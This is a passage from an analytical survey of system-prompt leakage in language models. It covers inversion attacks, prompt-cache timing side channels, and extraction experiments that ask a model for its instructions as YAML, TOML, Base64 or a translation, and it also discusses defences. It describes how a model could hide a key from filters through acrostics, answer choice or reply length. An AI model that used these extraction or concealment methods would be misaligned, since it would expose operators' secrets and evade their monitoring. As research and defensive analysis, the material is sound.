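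Lampson's fallback of limiting a channel's capacity is also weaker when the secret is a short fact. In June 2026 Schroeder de Witt argued in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting the number of leaked bits does not necessarily limit the harm. If a service and its owner can both work out which fact would do the most damage, such as whether a customer is likely to default on a loan, the service can use the whole channel for that fact, and one bit may be enough. This assumes that both agents are capable and share enough knowledge to choose the same fact without discussing it. A chatbot's user does not need that shared knowledge, because the user can ask about the fact directly. Schroeder de Witt accepted that reducing capacity still works when the harm is spread over many bits. A tight limit on replies could therefore protect the wording of a long system prompt but do little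 to protect a yes-or-no fact inside it.

### What ordinary answers reveal

Researchers have measured how much of a hidden prompt can be reconstructed from a model's normal output, without asking the model to repeat the prompt. They call this reconstruction language model inversion. It usually involves training a second model, the inverter, on many pairs of prompts and outputs to guess unseen prompts from the outputs they produce.

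Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, tried to recover hidden prompts from the probabilities that a model computes for its next token. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, computes 32,000 probabilities at each step, one for each token in its vocabulary. To test whether these probabilities retained traces of earlier text, the researchers replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym. The probabilities still differed many words later, mostly for tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose. An inverter trained on such probabilities recovered 27% of hidden prompts exactly from the basic 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and 23% from the chat version. An inverter trained instead on a sample of the chat model's text recovered none exactly.

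Chatbot users normally see only text, but they can collect more than one answer and use them to infer a hidden prompt. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, gave their inverter 64 text outputs for each hidden prompt, and it recovered 21% of the prompts exactly from the same chat model. For system prompts, they used four harmless requests that each asked for 16 short items, such as example questions that the assistant could answer. These requests contain nothing suspicious for a filter to block.

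The system-prompt inverter's training data consisted of 25,000 prompts that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had written from the names and descriptions of real chatbots. Its test set was 29 real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT. The reconstructions shared little wording with the originals, scoring only 6 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of words two texts share. But a separate model judged that about 66% of them would probably produce outputs similar to those of the originals.

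Its answers read like summaries. It had learned to write about 200 tokens, so it condensed longer test prompts from an average of 433 tokens to 204 and padded shorter ones from 108 to 173. The study's preferred measure, cosine similarity, compares numerical representations of two texts' meanings. Reconstructions of real system prompts scored 90 out of 100 on this measure. That is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-3.5's guesses in experiments by Morris and colleagues reached a cosine similarity of 78 with a BLEU score of only 4. The model that judged functional similarity was also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it often rejected prompts that were nearly the same.

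Their method can also miss part of a prompt. They describe a system prompt that makes an assistant act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and as a futurist after that. Someone who doesn't know the keyword sees only the historian's answers, so the inverter reconstructs only that half of the prompt.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) returned to probabilities but used many steps of output instead of one, because some parts of a prompt may not show up until later in the answer. This would normally require an enormous amount of data, but a model computes all its next-token probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers, its hidden state. They showed that a small selection of the probabilities contains all the information in that list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that an attacker would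 need about 4,600 values per step instead of 100,277. Their inverter recovered 51% of hidden prompts exactly from the chat version of Llama 2.

| Study | What the attacker sees | Short prompts recovered exactly | BLEU, short prompts | BLEU, GPT Store system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | 23% | 58 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 text outputs | 21% | 57 | 6 |
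| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities for 64 tokens | 51% | 79 | 11 |

All the short-prompt results come from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. For the GPT Store prompts, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Nazir and colleagues used Llama 2. The scores in the last column are much lower, so the 51% is a poor guide to the risk for system prompts. Even after further training on 50 real examples, the newer inverter scored only 16. Nazir and colleagues think this is probably because developers train chat models not to reveal system messages. The GPT Store prompts also differed from the short prompts the inverter had trained on. An operator can block this particular attack by choosing an interface that doesn't let outsiders obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens.

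Attackers who see only text have continued to improve their methods. In July 2026, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues described in *PTP* an inverter that works from a single text response. They had the target model generate text, reversed the order of the tokens, and trained a new model on the result, so that it learned to predict what came before a given passage. Since many prompts can lead to the same response, they aimed to find any prompt that would make the target respond similarly. Such an attacker recovers a prompt that produces similar responses but may never learn which prompt the operator wrote. A similar prompt may be enough for a rival who wants to copy a chatbot's behaviour.

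Recognising a system prompt is easier than reconstructing it. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (August 2026) proposed a way for operators to detect stolen prompts by comparing a suspect chatbot's answers with those of the original. Across eight benchmarks, the choice of system prompt accounted for 24.4% of the variation in numerical representations of the outputs. Under noninterference this figure would be about zero, so it roughly measures how far real system prompts are from that condition. In 118 of 128 scenarios, chatbots with copied prompts gave answers closer to the original's than chatbots with unrelated prompts did. The same comparison could help an outsider check a candidate text, although it is easier to tell a prompt from an unrelated one than from a slightly different draft.

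Some operators may want their system prompts to leave a trace. *PromptCOS* (Wang, Tao and Qin, 2025) adds a few extra tokens to a system prompt as a watermark, which the prompt's owner can later detect from a chatbot's text alone. The operator thus uses ordinary replies to carry a hidden message, much as Lampson's service could hide one in a bill.

Ordinary answers are much less likely to reveal a key. The synonym experiment suggests that changing a key would slightly alter the model's probabilities, so strict noninterference probably fails even here. But the inverter in that study had trouble with names. It reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. A random string like "violet-orbit-grapes-7421" would presumably be even harder to reconstruct. Zhang and colleagues also warned that their method may not suit anyone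 who needs an exact piece of text. Someone who wants the key has to get the model to write it down or answer questions about it.

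## Which kind of channel each disclosure uses

When a model writes out its key or its instructions, it usually does so in a reply to the user. Some disclosures instead happen through files, tools or the speed of the provider's servers. Each channel needs its own defence. For example, a provider can stop its customers from sharing a server's memory, but an operator cannot stop sending replies to users.

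### Replies that state the secret

Suppose a user asks for the instructions in YAML and the model answers with the line `key: violet-orbit-grapes-7421`. The reply is the output the operator deployed the model to produce, so in Lampson's terms it is a legitimate channel, like the bill. Anyone who reads the reply can see the key.

A reply that discloses the system prompt should not be called a covert channel. Lampson's definition excludes it because a reply exists to transfer information, and Kemmerer's excludes it because a block of text is an obvious container for data. The Orange Book's wording is looser, but Gligor saw no point in looking for covert channels where an ordinary request already releases the information.

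How a channel is labelled affects what an operator does next. An analyst who suspects a covert channel looks for the shared resource behind it, then blocks it or slows it down. Here the analyst would find only the reply, which the operator already knew about and has to keep open. The problem is what the model wrote in the reply. The same is true when the reply is a TOML file, a JSON file or a French translation.

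A reply in Base64 or ROT13 uses the same channel, but the encoding hides the key from a filter that searches for its plain text. An employee reading the conversation would still notice a string that isn't ordinary language, and could decode it in seconds.

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, classifies these cases differently. There, a covert channel hides data in a message's content, and a side channel leaks data through the message's other properties, such as its size or timing. Base64, invisible characters and the choice between synonyms therefore all count as covert. This division is practical for filtering the messages of an agent that an attacker has already compromised, which is Metere's purpose, because the filter has to rewrite content for a covert channel and change when messages are sent for a side channel.

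The division is less helpful for system prompts, because it groups a string that anyone can spot with word choices that look entirely normal. Metere's own filter depends on the difference between the two. It estimates that a Base64 string of *n* characters carries at most 6*n* bits, which it can do only because the string is visible.

### Text hidden in ordinary prose

A model could also write a harmless six-line poem about the sea in which the first letters of the lines spell "violet". The poem is still a reply, so the disclosure stays in the same class under Lampson's scheme. But a reader who doesn't know where to look sees only a poem, which makes the disclosure information hiding in Millen's sense.

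The standard model of information hiding is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this on condition that he can read everything, and he hopes to fool one prisoner with a forged message. The prisoners accept because they need to plan an escape, but they insist on a way to authenticate messages so that they can recognise forgeries. They also look for a way to hide the plan inside messages that seem innocent to the warden. Simmons called such a hidden means of communication a subliminal channel.

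The problem had a serious origin in systems for verifying a nuclear test ban, where the party hosting a communication channel had to be able to check that each message contained only the agreed data. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how a sender could defeat that check with a one-bit example:

1. The sender encrypts each message, and the host has a key that decrypts it.
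2. The sender secretly has two encryption keys. They turn the same message into two different ciphertexts, but the host's key decrypts both to the same text.
3. The sender uses the first key to signal a 0 and the second to signal a 1.
4. The host decrypts whichever ciphertext arrives and finds the expected message.
5. The receiver, who knows both encryption keys, encrypts the message with each and sees which result matches the ciphertext that arrived.

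The host would conclude that the message hid nothing, "which, technically speaking, is true". The sender conveys the extra bit by choosing between two equally valid ciphertexts.

In this design every hidden bit costs one bit of protection against forgery. Simmons found more room in digital signatures, which often require the signer to pick a random number. In ElGamal's signature scheme, the signer has a secret number *u*, picks a random number *r*, and publishes the message *m* with two further numbers, *x* and *y*. The signer calculates *x* from *r* and then chooses *y* so that

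> *m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1),

where *p* is a public prime number. A signer who wants to hide a message uses it in place of *r*. A receiver who has secretly learned *u* can then solve the equation for *r*, while everyone else can still verify the signature and notices nothing. The hidden message can be as long as the open one.

A language model's output can vary in a similar way, because many wordings of an answer are equally good and software picks between them partly at random. A reader cannot easily tell a random choice of synonym from one that encodes information.

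A chatbot's operator is in the warden's position, but can usually read the user's instructions that set up the code. A filter that checks only replies would pass the poem about the sea, while one that also reads the user's messages could find the request for a poem whose lines begin with the letters of the key. Whether a reply counts as information hiding therefore depends on what the operator inspects.

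### Files and tools

Many assistants can also save documents, send email or change records. If a model copies its system prompt into a document the user can open, the disclosure resembles Lampson's leaks through files. These files are storage channels in Lampson's scheme and overt channels in Kemmerer's.

Instructions leak only if the user can read them. A model that writes its instructions to a log only the operator can read has disclosed nothing to the user. If the log later appears on a page the user can open, it becomes a storage channel, even though the model has done nothing new. An operator who filters replies therefore needs to apply the same checks to everything a tool writes where the user can see it.

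Files can also leak information without containing any forbidden text. A model could save several empty documents and let the user count them, as in Saltzer's example. This is a covert storage channel, since people do not normally treat the number of files in a folder as a message. Tool calls can also hide information. Metere lists the order of fields in a JSON record as one carrier, because programs usually ignore that order. Five fields can be arranged in 120 ways.

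### How a shared cache makes text detectable

The servers that run language models can leak a system prompt without the model writing any of it. Providers save work by storing the results of processing one request and reusing them for later requests that begin with the same text. This is prompt caching, and it works as follows:

1. A request arrives that begins with an operator's system prompt. Before producing the first token of a reply, the model processes the whole input and calculates numbers called keys and values for each token. These keys have nothing to do with passwords.
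2. The server stores the numbers in what engineers call the key-value cache. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so any request that begins with the same text would produce the same numbers.
3. When another request arrives, the server compares its beginning with the stored text. It reuses the numbers for the part that matches and calculates only the rest.
4. The reply to the second request starts sooner. If different customers share the cache, someone who times the reply can infer that another customer recently sent the same text.

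Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, give the example of two users who each begin with "Imagine you are an IT expert and tell me how to install". One then types "Windows" and the other "Linux". For the second request, the server reuses its work on the shared words and processes only the last word. A match has to start at the first token, so a different opening word prevents any reuse.

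Because of this rule, an ordinary chatbot user can't use the cache to test guesses about the system prompt. The operator's software puts the real system prompt before whatever the user types, so the stored text always matches. The attacker has to be another customer of the same provider, whose account lets them put their own text at the beginning.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied this attacker in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*. They trained a classifier to detect from response times whether the server had reused stored numbers for one more token. They recovered system prompts one token at a time, with an average accuracy of 89% and about 111 requests per recovered token. At that rate, a 400-token system prompt would take roughly 45,000 requests.

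Wu and colleagues, in a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, used the order of replies instead of their speed. They mainly targeted SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. SGLang first served the waiting requests that shared the most text with what was in its cache, to make the most of that cache. An attacker could send several guesses at the next word and see which one got a reply first.

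In tests on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an attacker with no background knowledge recovered all or part of 95% of prompts. The rate was 98% when the attacker knew what the user had typed and wanted the fixed instructions around it, which is the case closest to a system prompt. It was 99% when the attacker knew the instructions and wanted the user's input. On average, the attacker recovered 81%, 91% and 99% of the text in these three cases, respectively.

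The attacker used a second language model to propose likely continuations, so over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses. But one rare token, "Frank" in "Frankish Kingdom", took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. A system prompt's standard phrases would presumably be among the easiest text to guess, and a random key such as "violet-orbit-grapes-7421" among the hardest.

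Both attacks reconstructed prompts on machines the researchers controlled. Wu and colleagues did not test public cloud services, where a guess may go to a different processor from the one that stores the text. Their attack recovered less text once more than about 200 users were active, because new requests pushed the old text out of memory.

### Caches in commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 language model providers for the effect in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, which no other customer could plausibly have sent, and then timed prompts that shared the first 95% of those letters and prompts that were entirely new. Without caching, both kinds would take equally long, apart from chance variation. They collected 250 timings of each kind and reported caching only if the probability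 of chance producing the difference was below about one in 100 million.

Tests detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, one customer's prompt sped up replies to another, which means the provider shared its cache globally. At OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, the global sharing affected a model that turns text into numbers for search, not the chat models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's chat models shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

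A single response time gave some evidence but did not settle whether a prompt had been reused. When the researchers tried to tell reused prompts from new ones, their average precision was mostly around 0.8, where guessing would score about 0.5. Accuracy fell towards guessing as prompts became shorter. They could not reconstruct another customer's prompt with a practical attack because they could not reliably detect one additional matching token. Repeating a measurement was also difficult because the attacker's first guess enters the cache and speeds up the repeat.

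Gu and colleagues thought Song and colleagues' method was unlikely to threaten real services at the time, partly because it ran without network delays and required clearing the cache between measurements. The risk also seems modest in vLLM, another open-source serving program. MITRE's official vulnerability record, *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 2.6 out of 10.

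Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending global sharing or updating their documentation. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* now states that each customer project has its own cache for the Claude models. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that cache entries last five minutes or an hour, which also limits how long an attacker has to test a guess.

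### Why separating the cache works and disguising it does not

Gu and colleagues recommended giving each user a separate cache. They also suggested delaying replies that reuse stored text so that they look like replies to new text. The provider would still save computing time, but its customers would no longer get faster replies.

In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (November 2026) showed that the delay does not hide the reuse. When a server skips some work, it starts on the next requests in the queue sooner, so those requests finish earlier. On one otherwise idle server, reusing 1,024 tokens made all 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore time other requests in the queue instead of the reply to the guess.

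Sun and Xiao tested this by replaying recorded traffic from a commercial service on a single server running at up to half its capacity. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of giving that answer when it is not. One attempt gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Adding random delays to every reply helped only when the delays were very long. On an idle server, cutting the advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 9 to 16 times the amount by which the waiting requests had moved forward.

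The attack tests whether an exact text is in the cache and does not reconstruct an unknown one. It could still help someone who has found an old copy of a system prompt online check whether the product still uses it. Sun and Xiao did not measure any deployed service, and the risk in practice depends on settings they could not see.

They also proved that the conflict between speed and secrecy is unavoidable. They applied noninterference, which here requires that the probabilities of everything other customers observe stay the same whether or not the server reuses stored text. If no customer within the provider's usage limits can detect a difference, then no such customer can benefit from text that others have stored, because any speed-up a customer can notice also gives that customer information.

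The remedy is to stop sharing between customers. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), the published attacks all work because servers label stored text by its tokens alone, regardless of who sent it. A provider can add a value unique to each account, known as a salt, when it calculates the label. Two accounts that send identical text then get different labels, and neither can reuse the other's work. The drawback, as *Mirage* (2026) points out, is that customers no longer benefit from each other's common openings.

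An operator protecting a system prompt loses little from this. All its conversations go through its own account, so they can still reuse the system prompt, while outsiders cannot. The arrangement works less well when a reseller serves many operators through one account, because the provider sees them as a single customer. Sun and Xiao recommend that the reseller supply a separate value for each operator.

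Kemmerer's matrix works well on this problem. The table below applies it to a shared server (M for modifies, R for refers to).

| Attribute of the server | Operator's request | Outsider's request |
|---|---|---|
| Stored results for a given text | M | R, M |
| Queue of waiting requests | M | R, M |
| Memory left for stored results | M | R, M |

The cache leak, in the first row, meets Kemmerer's conditions for a timing channel, except that the operator's software is not designed to send information this way. Researchers usually call such an accidental leak a side channel. Like Wray's disk arm, the cache has features of both storage and timing channels.

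Separate labels split the first row in two. The operator's requests then modify only the operator's stored results, and the outsider's requests refer only to the outsider's. The other rows remain shared, so an outsider may still notice that the server is busy, as in Lampson's example of system load. Sun and Xiao found that with separate labels, nothing about the text leaks if the length of the operator's replies does not depend on the text. A system prompt that asks for long answers breaks this condition, and the load it creates might reveal a little about the prompt.

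The method works here because engineers decide in advance what the server stores and can give each customer a separate part of it. For a chatbot's reply, the same matrix has one important row, the text, which the model writes and the user reads. Engineers can't split that row because a conversation requires the user to read what the model writes.

### Length, choice and silence

Some disclosures are harder to classify. A model could make the number of sentences in its reply match a digit of the key. Metere treats message size as a side channel, but a user who can read the reply can also count its sentences. For that user, length is a feature of a legitimate output, and concealing a digit in it is information hiding.

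Length becomes a side channel for an eavesdropper who sees only encrypted traffic, because encryption hides the words but not their length. Gu and colleagues cite work by Weiss and colleagues, who partly reconstructed encrypted replies from the sizes of the data packets that carried them.

The time a reply takes can also reveal its length. Suppose the operator's software waits for a complete reply, finds the key in it and sends a standard apology instead. The user never sees the original reply, but longer replies take longer to generate, so the delay before the apology may reveal how long the original was. The filter closes the legitimate channel but leaves a timing channel, which the operator could close by sending every reply after the same delay.

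Information hidden in a legitimate channel is harder to detect when it is carried by a choice between two correct answers. Asked to name an Italian city, a model could say Rome if it may approve refunds above £100 and Milan if it may not. Both answers are correct, just as both of Simmons's ciphertexts decrypt to the right message, so checking the answer for accuracy would not reveal the hidden information.

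American postal censors faced the same difficulty during the Second World War and sometimes reworded telegrams in case the wording was a code. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The change had disrupted the message even though the censor didn't know what it meant.

Such a choice can also reflect the system prompt without encoding a message. A travel company's prompt, for example, might make Rome the more likely answer because it mentions hotels there. A user who notices the preference infers something about the prompt, as in the inversion experiments. Strict noninterference forbids both this influence and encoded messages, while a search for information hiding covers only encoded messages.

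Silence is the smallest of these signals. Metere concedes that no filter can stop a compromised agent from leaking one bit by choosing whether to send a message. In a chat, where every question calls for an answer, an empty reply is one of the possible replies, so it uses the legitimate channel. A refusal uses the same channel and can also carry information.

The two classifications differ when an agent sends messages on its own initiative. If it normally emails a report every morning, a missing report can be a signal. Under Lampson's scheme, this signal would probably belong with the bill, since the email is a proper output and the agent chooses whether to produce it. Under Kemmerer's, it looks more like a timing channel, because the receiver needs a clock to tell that the report is late.

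| Disclosure | Lampson's class | Later term | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAML, JSON or a translation in a reply | Legitimate | Overt channel | The reply openly states the secret |
| Base64 or ROT13 in a reply | Legitimate | Overt channel, obscured content | A filter may miss it, but the string is visible |
| First letters or word choice | Legitimate | Information hiding | The reply reads as ordinary prose |
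| Text in a file or tool result the user can open | Storage | Overt channel | The file is a normal container for data |
| Number of empty files | Storage | Covert storage channel | The user observes a state, not a text |
| Speed or order of replies from a shared cache | Covert | Timing channel, usually accidental | Stored text changes when replies arrive |
| Reply length, seen by the user | Legitimate | Information hiding | Length is a feature of the reply |
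| Reply length, seen through encryption | Covert | Side channel | Size escapes although the words do not |
| Delay before a standard apology | Covert | Timing channel | The wait reflects the withheld reply |
| Choice between two correct answers | Legitimate | Information hiding | Either answer passes inspection |
| Empty reply in a chat | Legitimate | Overt channel, or information hiding if coded | It is one of the possible replies |
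| Missing message from an agent | Legitimate | Timing channel | The receiver has to know when to expect it |

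## Experiments that ask for the system prompt in another form

A system prompt contains the same information in YAML, French or Morse code, so by Sabelfeld and Sands's reasoning, a policy that protects the text has to protect every reversible encoding of it. Language models don't do this consistently. A model may refuse to reveal its instructions when asked directly, write them out as YAML, and refuse again when asked for Morse code. Two research teams measured this in 2026. One sent a single request to seven models in thirteen formats, and the other tried many kinds of request on 363 models.

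### One request in thirteen formats

*Automated Framework to Evaluate and Harden LLM System Instructions against Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) is the current version of the study that supplied the violet-orbit-grapes key. The researchers started with 80 system prompts for assistants in fields such as finance and healthcare, each containing something sensitive, such as an internal variable or a confidential policy. They asked the models for the protected information directly and kept the 46 prompts for which every model consistently refused or gave a safe answer, so direct requests had a success rate of zero from the start.

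For each of these prompts, they sent the model one sentence asking it to print its system instruction in a named format. They used only formats that the model had already produced correctly for a harmless request. Another language model then judged whether the reply disclosed anything protected. The attack success rate is the share of system prompts for which the judge found a leak. The table shows nine of the thirteen formats.

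| Format | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small 4 | Phi-3.5 MoE | Granite 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAML | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| TOML | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| JSON | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Gitignore file | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Cron comment | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
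| Leetspeak | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ROT13 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Base64 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Morse code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

A gitignore file lists the files that the version-control program Git should skip, and the program cron runs jobs on a schedule. Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits, so "violet" might become "v10l3t".

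GPT-4.1-mini leaked 44 of the 46 prompts in YAML and only three in Morse code. The low rates for Morse code and Base64 may reflect encoding or judging errors rather than better protection. A model that can encode a harmless example may still garble a whole system prompt, and the judge may miss a leak that it cannot decode.

GPT-4.1-mini leaked 11 prompts in JSON and 42 in TOML. This difference is hard to explain with Sahu and colleagues' idea that requests for data files pass for routine formatting, which should apply equally to JSON, since programmers know it at least as well as TOML. On IBM's Granite, JSON had the highest leak rate of any format. An operator therefore cannot rely on one model's list of dangerous formats for another model.

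### What counted as a leak

The judge could answer only "leakage" or "no leakage". Leakage included verbatim text, fragments, paraphrases, encoded versions and anything else that could help someone reconstruct the system prompt. A TOML file that listed an assistant's rules but left out its key would count the same as one that included the key. The 0.96 for YAML is therefore the rate at which any protected content leaked, and the rate for keys alone could be much lower. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and propose measuring how much of each prompt leaks.

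The test sentence also differed from the direct questions in more than format. Sahu and colleagues describe the direct questions as requests for protected details, such as confidential variables, whereas the test sentence asked for the whole system instruction. Some models might have printed the instruction even if the sentence had not mentioned a format. Sending the same sentence without the format would have isolated the format's effect.

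GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies to the original prompts, including its own. Human reviewers checked a random sample of the judgments, but the researchers do not report how often the reviewers agreed with the judge. A judge that was too strict or too lenient would shift every rate in the table, though this alone would not easily produce a gap as wide as the one between YAML and Morse code.

### Averages higher than their highest member

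The study also groups the formats into four categories and reports what it calls an average for each. For GPT-4.1-mini, the reported average for structured formats is 0.98, but the rates for the three formats in that category are 0.96 (YAML), 0.91 (TOML) and 0.24 (JSON), which average 0.70. For the first four models, every published category figure is at least as high as the highest rate for a single format in that category. The figures look like the share of system prompts that leaked in at least one of the category's formats.

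That is a useful quantity, because an attacker can try several formats and needs only one to work. But the figures for Mistral Small 4, Phi-3.5 and Granite, which the researchers added later, are ordinary averages. The published table therefore mixes two measures, and it makes the older models look worse by comparison. Calculating an ordinary average for every model from the rates for single formats gives these ranges:

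| Category | Formats | Lowest and highest average among the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Structured formats | YAML, TOML, JSON | 0.54–0.81 |
| Logs and protocols | Gitignore, cron, HTTP header, system log | 0.34–0.65 |
| Altered characters | Leetspeak, ROT13, Base64, Pig Latin | 0.11–0.51 |
| Symbols | Morse code, emoji | 0.00–0.17 |

The categories come in this order for all seven models, so the study's main finding still holds after the correction. Its claim that structured formats often leaked more than 90% of the time is less well supported, because only three of the 91 published rates exceed 90%, all of them for GPT-4.1-mini.

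The number of system prompts tested is also uncertain. Each rate is a fraction of the prompts tested, and the rates for the three later models fit totals of 29, 30 and 34 instead of 46. The other prompts may have been left out because these models failed to protect them when asked directly. If so, each model was tested on a different selection of prompts, and small differences between models mean little. All seven models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers chose models that do not reason at length before answering because many applications use them to save money.

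### Rewriting the system prompt

Sahu and colleagues then tried to reduce the leaks without changing the models, by having a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt before deployment. In the violet-orbit-grapes example, the original prompt ordered secrecy in a single sentence. The rewritten prompt forbade disclosing any part of the key or anything that could help reconstruct it, told the model to refuse requests that would lead it to do so, and gave this rule priority over any other instruction. It did not mention YAML or any other format.

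| Model | YAML, original | YAML, rewritten | TOML, original | TOML, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Granite 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

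The rewriting nearly stopped the leaks from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4.1-mini still leaked 29 of its 46 prompts in YAML. Llama 3 8B improved least. Its leak rates for Pig Latin, ROT13 and leetspeak rose slightly, but each increase was only one or two system prompts and could easily be chance.

Part of the drop may come from a change of judge. For the rewritten prompts, the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They saw this as protection against the bias of any single judge, but it means that the wording and the judge changed together. A stricter secrecy instruction can also make an assistant refuse harmless questions, which a leak rate does not measure.

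Longer warnings also helped in a test on newer models, though less. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that picks extraction strategies based on the target's responses. They scored the recovered text on its similarity in meaning to the real system prompt, with 1 being identical. Across GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, the average was 0.72 with no defence. A simple order not to reveal the prompt reduced it by 6.0%, to 0.68. A long description of known attacks, with instructions for responding to them, reduced it by 18.4%, to 0.59. For Claude Opus 4.5, the score was slightly higher with the simple order than with no defence.

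These percentages are not comparable with the drops in the table above, because Zheng and colleagues' agent could change its approach after a refusal, while Sahu and colleagues always sent the same sentence. The similarity score also falls slowly, because system prompts for similar assistants resemble each other anyway. Both experiments show that better wording reduces leaks without stopping them. *PRISM* (2026) reports a similar weakness in systems where several models pass work to one another. Defences written into the prompt still let secrets out in 49.3% of the tasks that involved encoded leaks.

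### A secret code and 363 models

Serpa and colleagues avoided the need for a judge. In their Nevan campaign, they gave every model a system prompt with the same random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. The order ruled out "metaphor, translation, riddles, acrostics, or games". They counted a capture only when the code itself appeared in a reply.

An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carried out the attacks while a researcher steered it. Software between the agent and its targets blacked out the code in each reply before passing the reply on, and reported whether the agent had succeeded. The targets came from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Serpa and colleagues removed duplicates from OpenRouter's list and froze it at 363 entries on 6 October 2026.

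The agent captured the code from 296 of them. Seventeen others could not take part, for example because they produced only audio or were no longer available, so the agent succeeded with 86% of the models that could. It also captured the code from four models released after the freeze. The table sorts all 300 captures by the kind of request that first succeeded.

| What the request asked the model to do | First captures |
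|---|---|
| Translate its instructions | 125 |
| Reword them in simpler English | 67 |
| Reword them in another language | 26 |
| Adapt them for another country's market | 19 |
| Lay them out differently | 6 |
| Fill in a form with details from the conversation | 21 |
| Reason in a part of the reply that the user supposedly could not see | 19 |
| Other | 17 |

The first five rows add up to 243, so four out of five captures came from asking for the instructions in another language, other words or a new layout. Nearly all of these took a single message. The translation requests worked even though the system prompt explicitly forbade translation. There was no second group of models whose system prompt lacked that ban, so nobody can tell whether the ban had no effect or too little.

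The agent tried French translation first and stopped attacking a model once it had captured the code, so only the models that had resisted went on to the next request. The table therefore does not rank the techniques, and French translation, which accounts for 116 captures, may be no more effective than the others. The experiment also included several of Sahu and colleagues' models. Of these, GPT-4.1-mini revealed the code when asked for French, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed it when asked for simpler English.

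Counting only exact copies makes the result easy to check, but it misses many of the leaks that Sahu and colleagues looked for. A reply that gave the code in Base64 or ROT13, or gave only half of it, would not count. The rule was apparently less strict about capitalization. In the published example of form-filling, the reply gives the whole code in capitals, although the original mixes capitals and small letters. The code has 14 letters, so someone who saw only the all-capitals version would still have 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible codes to try. A computer could test them all quickly if nothing limited the number of attempts.

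### The models that kept the code

Fifty models never disclosed the code, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Half of the fifty are OpenAI models. Newer models generally did better, but GPT-5.4 disclosed the code in a Chinese paraphrase while the older GPT-5 never disclosed it.

The researcher steered the agent through about 2,700 further conversations with the remaining targets, and it captured one more code, from Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 601 of these conversations, the agent asked for the instructions as program code, configuration files or other data formats, including TOML, but none of these attempts succeeded.

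This result does not necessarily contradict Sahu and colleagues, who found TOML and YAML very effective, because the agent made these requests mainly to models that had already resisted translation and paraphrase. Another 544 conversations using languages and localisation also captured nothing from the same group, so the models left at this stage were hard to attack by any method. Nevan does not estimate how well TOML would have worked on the 296 models that had already leaked.

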